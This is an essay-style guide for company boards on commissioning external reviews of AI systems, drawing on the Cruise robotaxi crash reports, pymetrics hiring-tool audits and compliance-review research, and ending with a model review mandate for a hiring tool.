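Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, and that GM was one of the firm's clients. Yet Quinn Emanuel mentions that Cruise finally disclosed the dragging to NHTSA "at the urging of GM". Smith also criticises the redactions in Exponent's report, which hide even the number of cameras on the taxi.

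### What a conformity finding would have left out

*CEDAR-42001* assesses the crash as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might, using only public records. It splits the standard into 159 questions and finds enough evidence to answer 51. It records 50 nonconformities, but so many are to be expected because crash investigators mostly write down what went wrong. The result therefore doesn't measure how well Cruise was run as a whole.

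For each finding, the researchers usefully identify whether the weakness lies in the company's governance or in a layer of the machine, such as its sensors, and recommend an action. Two of the major nonconformities concern Cruise's communication and the taxi's behaviour after the collision. An ordinary audit record would give them the same grade and different clause numbers. Better disclosure procedures would address the communication failing, while the other calls for tests of the software behind the decision to pull over. A board told only that there were two major nonconformities might send both to the compliance department.

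Good audit results can also hide differences in the strength of the evidence behind them. The researchers invented a robot company whose records met 143 of the 159 requirements. Only 49 of those 143 had strong evidence that the company monitored the required practice, improved it and coordinated it across the system. That share, 34%, ranged from 22% to 46% under different scoring rules. Because the company is fictitious and one analyst wrote the questions, the figures illustrate the gap but don't measure how common it is.

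### The directors' own duties

Directors remain responsible even if they hire a reviewer. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, but only if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. A director could rely on a law firm's view of disclosure duties, but hardly on its view of collision software. ISO/IEC 38507, a 2022 guidance standard for governing bodies, likewise keeps accountability for AI with the board.

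EY and its co-authors advise business leaders to consider reviews even where no law requires them, and to decide which type they need and whether an outsider should carry it out. Accountants sell these reviews, so their advice on choosing one carefully deserves more weight than their encouragement to commission one.

### The decision the review must inform

A board may want a review to help it approve a purchase, release a product, answer a regulator or understand an accident. One review can rarely serve all four purposes well. A review of a narrow question costs less but may miss a danger nobody thought of. Broadening the question tends to produce comments too general to support a decision.

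Before approving the budget, the directors can write down what they would do after a good, a bad and an inconclusive result. If the employer in the hiring case would renew its contract with the vendor whatever the reviewer found, it should save the money. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* makes the related point that early audits of hiring software could not produce accountability on their own.

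### Organisation or system

EY sorts reviews into three types. Governance assessments cover policies, processes and people, conformity assessments cover compliance with laws or standards, and performance assessments cover measured results such as accuracy. An organisation-wide review may still be valid after a model update, while a review of one system gives better evidence about the people that system affects.

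Two studies of pymetrics, a hiring software company, show how much a review's findings depend on what the reviewer examines. The company's software screened job applicants by how they played online games. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the code in 2020 and confirmed that it tested each new model against the 0.80 minimum for impact ratios. They could not get a biased model past the test by using manipulated data. They agreed with the company not to examine its yearly checks on models already in use.

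*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications from December 2018 to December 2022. The software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.80 threshold in US guidelines on discrimination. But US guidelines apply that threshold to each job separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, about 82 (10.6%) had a ratio below 0.80 and a difference too large to put down to chance, even after a correction for the number of positions tested. Most applicants had not stated their race, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

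Both studies can be right. The pre-release test worked as described, but it used a reference group of past players, and applicants for a particular job may be quite different.

The board can choose a type of review by deciding what it wants to be able to say afterwards. A governance review or a certificate may be enough to support a statement about how the vendor manages AI. The reviewer needs live results for each job to support a statement about what happens to applicants.

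### Criteria

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own rules, from an adequacy review, which checks whether those rules are good enough. Boards easily confuse the two. Compliance is easier to judge, but a company with weak rules can pass a compliance review, as it can under the Illinois law. The paper is about developers of the most capable models, but the distinction applies equally to an employer's policy on rejecting applicants.

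The board also has to decide how specific the checks on a policy should be. A reviewer could use the policy as written, convert it into a list of safeguards and check each one, or rate how mature each process is. If the policy promises that "recruiters carefully consider every rejection", the reviewer has to decide what "carefully" means. Anyone can check whether "recruiters sign off every rejection", but that requirement no longer protects anybody. "Recruiters reverse at least 90% of planted wrong rejections" is harder to test but much more useful.

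Before work starts, the directors can test each criterion by asking the reviewer to describe a realistic result that would fail it. If the reviewer cannot do so for a criterion, it is too vague. The directors should then ask whether a rejected applicant would consider the passing results acceptable.

### Level of assurance

A higher level of assurance costs more. According to Homewood and colleagues, fees typically rise with the time spent, and the review also requires staff interviews and management attention. Limited assurance may be enough for a tool that sorts internal documents. It is a poor choice where people could lose their jobs or be injured if the reviewer wrongly concludes that "nothing has come to our attention".

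EY points out that an accountant can use ISAE 3000 to assess a management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike a certificate, the accountant's report would state its level of assurance.

The board should also ask which measured results would be conclusive given the sample size. Suppose the hiring tool ranks a full year's applicants, 1,200 from one group and 1,600 from the other, and selects 30% of the larger group. The measured impact ratio would have to be just over 0.90 for its whole 95% interval to lie above 0.80, and about 0.70 or lower for the whole interval to lie below 0.80. A ratio between those values would be inconclusive. If the directors expect a ratio of about 0.85, they should either pay for more data or decide now how they will act on an inconclusive result.

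### Access to data, models, staff and suppliers

Homewood and colleagues describe four layers of information: how a company says it is organised, its internal procedures, evidence of what staff do, and the technology. Their "minimalist" review uses only the first layer, mostly organisation charts and published documents. Such a review is quick and exposes few secrets, but it would not have found recruiters who skip CVs.

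Giving reviewers deeper access brings security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. To reduce the risks, companies can use reading rooms and log every file a reviewer opens. Pymetrics had Wilson and colleagues work inside a virtual computer it provided, so its code and data stayed there. However, pymetrics drew the random sample of five client projects they examined. A more cautious contract would have the reviewer draw the sample.

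Interviews can be harder to arrange than access to documents. Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access to its employees, but layoffs in December 2023 made some of them unavailable. Quinn Emanuel also could not interview two remote-assistance contractors who, according to Cruise's notes, had said that the taxi moved after the impact. A board should therefore include contractors on the interview list from the start and have the interviews done before any planned redundancies.

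The contract should include separate terms for suppliers, naming the person at each one to tell about a flaw in its model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year at which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many companies use online.

Before signing, the employer can test the promised access by picking one rejected applicant at random and asking the vendor for that person's score, the model version and the log of the recruiter's review. A vendor that cannot produce these within a week is unlikely to support a full review.

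### Competence and independence

Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, model evaluators, AI audit firms, security specialists, consultants and law firms as possible reviewers, alone or in combination. A joint team covers more subjects than a single firm but is harder to manage, and someone has to take responsibility for questions that don't clearly belong to any one specialist, which nobody did at Cruise.

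The board can judge a prospective lead reviewer's competence by describing a plausible failure and asking how they would find it. For the hiring tool, the failure might be that recruiters approve rejections without reading them. A reviewer who proposes to inspect the sign-offs has not understood the problem, because a sign-off does not show that the recruiter read the rejection.

Independence depends partly on who hires the reviewer. Factories in Gujarat bought false pollution reports, which shows why no board should let the managers or vendor under review choose the reviewer. A committee of independent directors can make the appointment. It should ask for a list of everyone the findings could embarrass and check whether the reviewer works for any of them. GM was a client of Quinn Emanuel, so by that test GM's role needed either a separate reviewer or a plain statement that nobody had examined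 it.

Payment terms can also help protect a reviewer's independence. Pymetrics funded the audit by Wilson and colleagues through a grant to their university, paid in full before they delivered any findings. The researchers did not tell the company in advance which tests they would run, and they published the contract and the budget. These are good terms, but they did not remove every tie to the company. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the resulting paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

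### Timing

The Carnegie Mellon researchers favour early reviews, but there are no live results to examine before launch. For a tool that affects jobs, it is sensible to do a short review before launch and a fuller one once enough people have applied.

If the hiring vendor retrains its model every quarter, a year's 2,800 applicants form four samples of about 700, each for a different model. The employer could ask the vendor to leave the model unchanged for a year, but that would delay improvements. The reviewer could instead test past applications first and new ones later, as after the earlier retraining, but would have to leave out any that the vendor used in training, because they could make the model look better than it is.

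The board can compare how long the review will take with how long the vendor usually goes between changes to the model. If the review takes longer, the report will describe a model that the vendor has already changed, and the board should examine the vendor's update procedure as well.

The board also has to decide whether a finding of noncompliance can delay a release. In the minimalist version that Homewood and colleagues describe, it can't delay anything. In their more ambitious versions, the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A board that wants the review to have any force should name those areas before the launch date becomes hard to move.

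### Who receives the full report

The directors should receive the full report at the same time as management, in the reviewer's own words. Quinn Emanuel also briefed the Cruise and GM boards orally during its work, which let them act before the review was finished. However, oral briefings leave directors with little to check later.

Homewood and colleagues describe options for disclosure outside the boardroom that range from silence to a detailed public report. They also suggest giving employees a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement. Announcing only that a review took place is the weakest form of disclosure, and it is less honest than silence because customers will assume that the company passed without the company having to say so.

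Redacting parts of the full report is reasonable. Wilson and colleagues' contract kept only source code, data and internal manuals confidential, and let them publish unfavourable results. The agreement behind Bommasani and colleagues' study also gave pymetrics no veto. For any shortened version, the board can ask the reviewer to confirm in writing that readers would reach the same conclusion from it as from the full report.

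### Legal privilege or publication

Companies often commission sensitive reviews through their lawyers. In many countries, confidential communications made to obtain legal advice are privileged, so opponents in a lawsuit generally cannot demand them. The underlying facts, such as a hiring tool's selection rates, are not protected. Privilege can encourage staff to speak freely and lets directors hear bad news before deciding how to respond. But a company cannot easily use a secret report to reassure anyone, and publishing it may give up the privilege, sometimes for related documents too.

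Cruise's boards soon lost control of this choice. Quinn Emanuel marked every page of its report as privileged, but on 12 January 2024 a judge at the utilities commission ordered Cruise to attach the report to a request to approve a settlement. Cruise released it on 25 January. When prosecutors agreed to suspend the criminal case, they counted it in Cruise's favour that the company had published the findings and shared some privileged documents. Cruise still paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and the utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

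If the board expects to show the result to customers, regulators or the public, it should commission an ordinary review and get legal advice on the findings separately. If it mainly needs to know its legal position after an accident, a privileged review makes sense, but the directors should still ask how they would feel if a court made the report public. Privilege rules vary by country, so the board needs a lawyer's advice before the reviewer writes anything down.

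### Fixes and new reviews

A board can let managers report on their own fixes, ask internal audit to check them, or pay the reviewer to test again. Managers know the details but want to close the matter. The reviewer is more objective, unless the reviewer's firm designed the fixes.

Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations and later said it had implemented them. The agreement with prosecutors goes further by requiring the company to send them yearly progress reports. A private board can copy this by giving every failing an owner, a deadline and a repeat of the test that exposed it. For example, a new round of planted rejections could close the finding on missed CVs, but a statement that the recruiters have been trained should not.

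Reviews can follow a calendar, an event or somebody's judgement that one is due. Homewood and colleagues favour one every 12 months in their more ambitious versions. Scheduled reviews are hard to evade but can miss what happens between them, while managers can argue about whether an event was serious enough to trigger a review. The board should therefore combine a yearly review with triggers that a junior employee could recognise without asking permission, such as a new model version, a new country or an impact ratio below 0.80 in any quarter. A trigger need not lead to a full review. A low quarterly ratio may be due to chance, so the first step could be to recalculate it with more data.

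### When to wait

A company needs an inventory of its AI systems before it commissions a review. Without one, managers will put forward the systems they know about, which are probably the best documented, and the reviewer may never hear of a screening tool that one branch bought on its own. For each system, the inventory should record the owner, the supplier, the version, the decisions it affects and who would be harmed if it failed. The board can then spend its review budget on the system that could do the most harm.

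A board should also delay a review if it knows of a fault. The employer already knows that its recruiters caught only 40% of the planted mistakes, so testing them again before anything changes would be a waste. If the system is harming people, the board should stop it first. Cruise paused its operations nationwide well before either firm reported.

Small companies may do better with an internal test or a review shared with other customers of the same vendor. Homewood and colleagues note that some costs stay the same however narrow the review is. Appointing one contact person and meeting the lawyers early can at least prevent expensive delays.

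### A model mandate for the hiring tool

This mandate assumes the employer has changed its software so that recruiters must open the CV, and the vendor has redesigned the alarm to cover rejected applicants. The required score of 96 out of 100 allows for luck, because recruiters whose true catch rate is 90% of mistakes would reach it only about 2% of the time.

| Subject | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Decision | The board will use the report to decide whether to renew, change or end its use of the tool for customer-service jobs. |
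| Scope | The live model, the recruiters' review of rejections and the accuracy alarm. |
| Criteria | Impact ratio: pass if the whole 95% interval is at least 0.80, fail if all of it is lower, otherwise inconclusive. Recruiters: reverse at least 96 of 100 planted wrong rejections. Alarm: detect a simulated rise in wrong rejections within a month. |
| Assurance | Reasonable. If the evidence falls short, the reviewer reports that and does not lower the level. |
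| Access | Raw logs, training code, the live model file, recruiters and the vendor's engineers. The reviewer draws all samples and keeps the tests secret from recruiters and the vendor. |
| Reviewer | The audit committee appoints a team with audit, machine-learning and recruitment skills and no work for the vendor in the past two years. The employer pays in full before it sees any findings. |
| Timing | First results on past applications in six weeks; final results after one full quarter on the same model version. |
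| Reporting | The board and the vendor receive the full report. The reviewer approves a public summary, which appears after the vendor has had 30 days to fix faults. The reviewer tells the board at once about any continuing harm. |
| Privilege | None for the report. Lawyers advise on it separately. |
| Fixes | The head of risk assigns each one an owner and a deadline. The reviewer repeats the failed test. |
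| New review | Every 12 months, and for the affected safeguards after any retraining, new type of job, new country or quarterly ratio below 0.80. |
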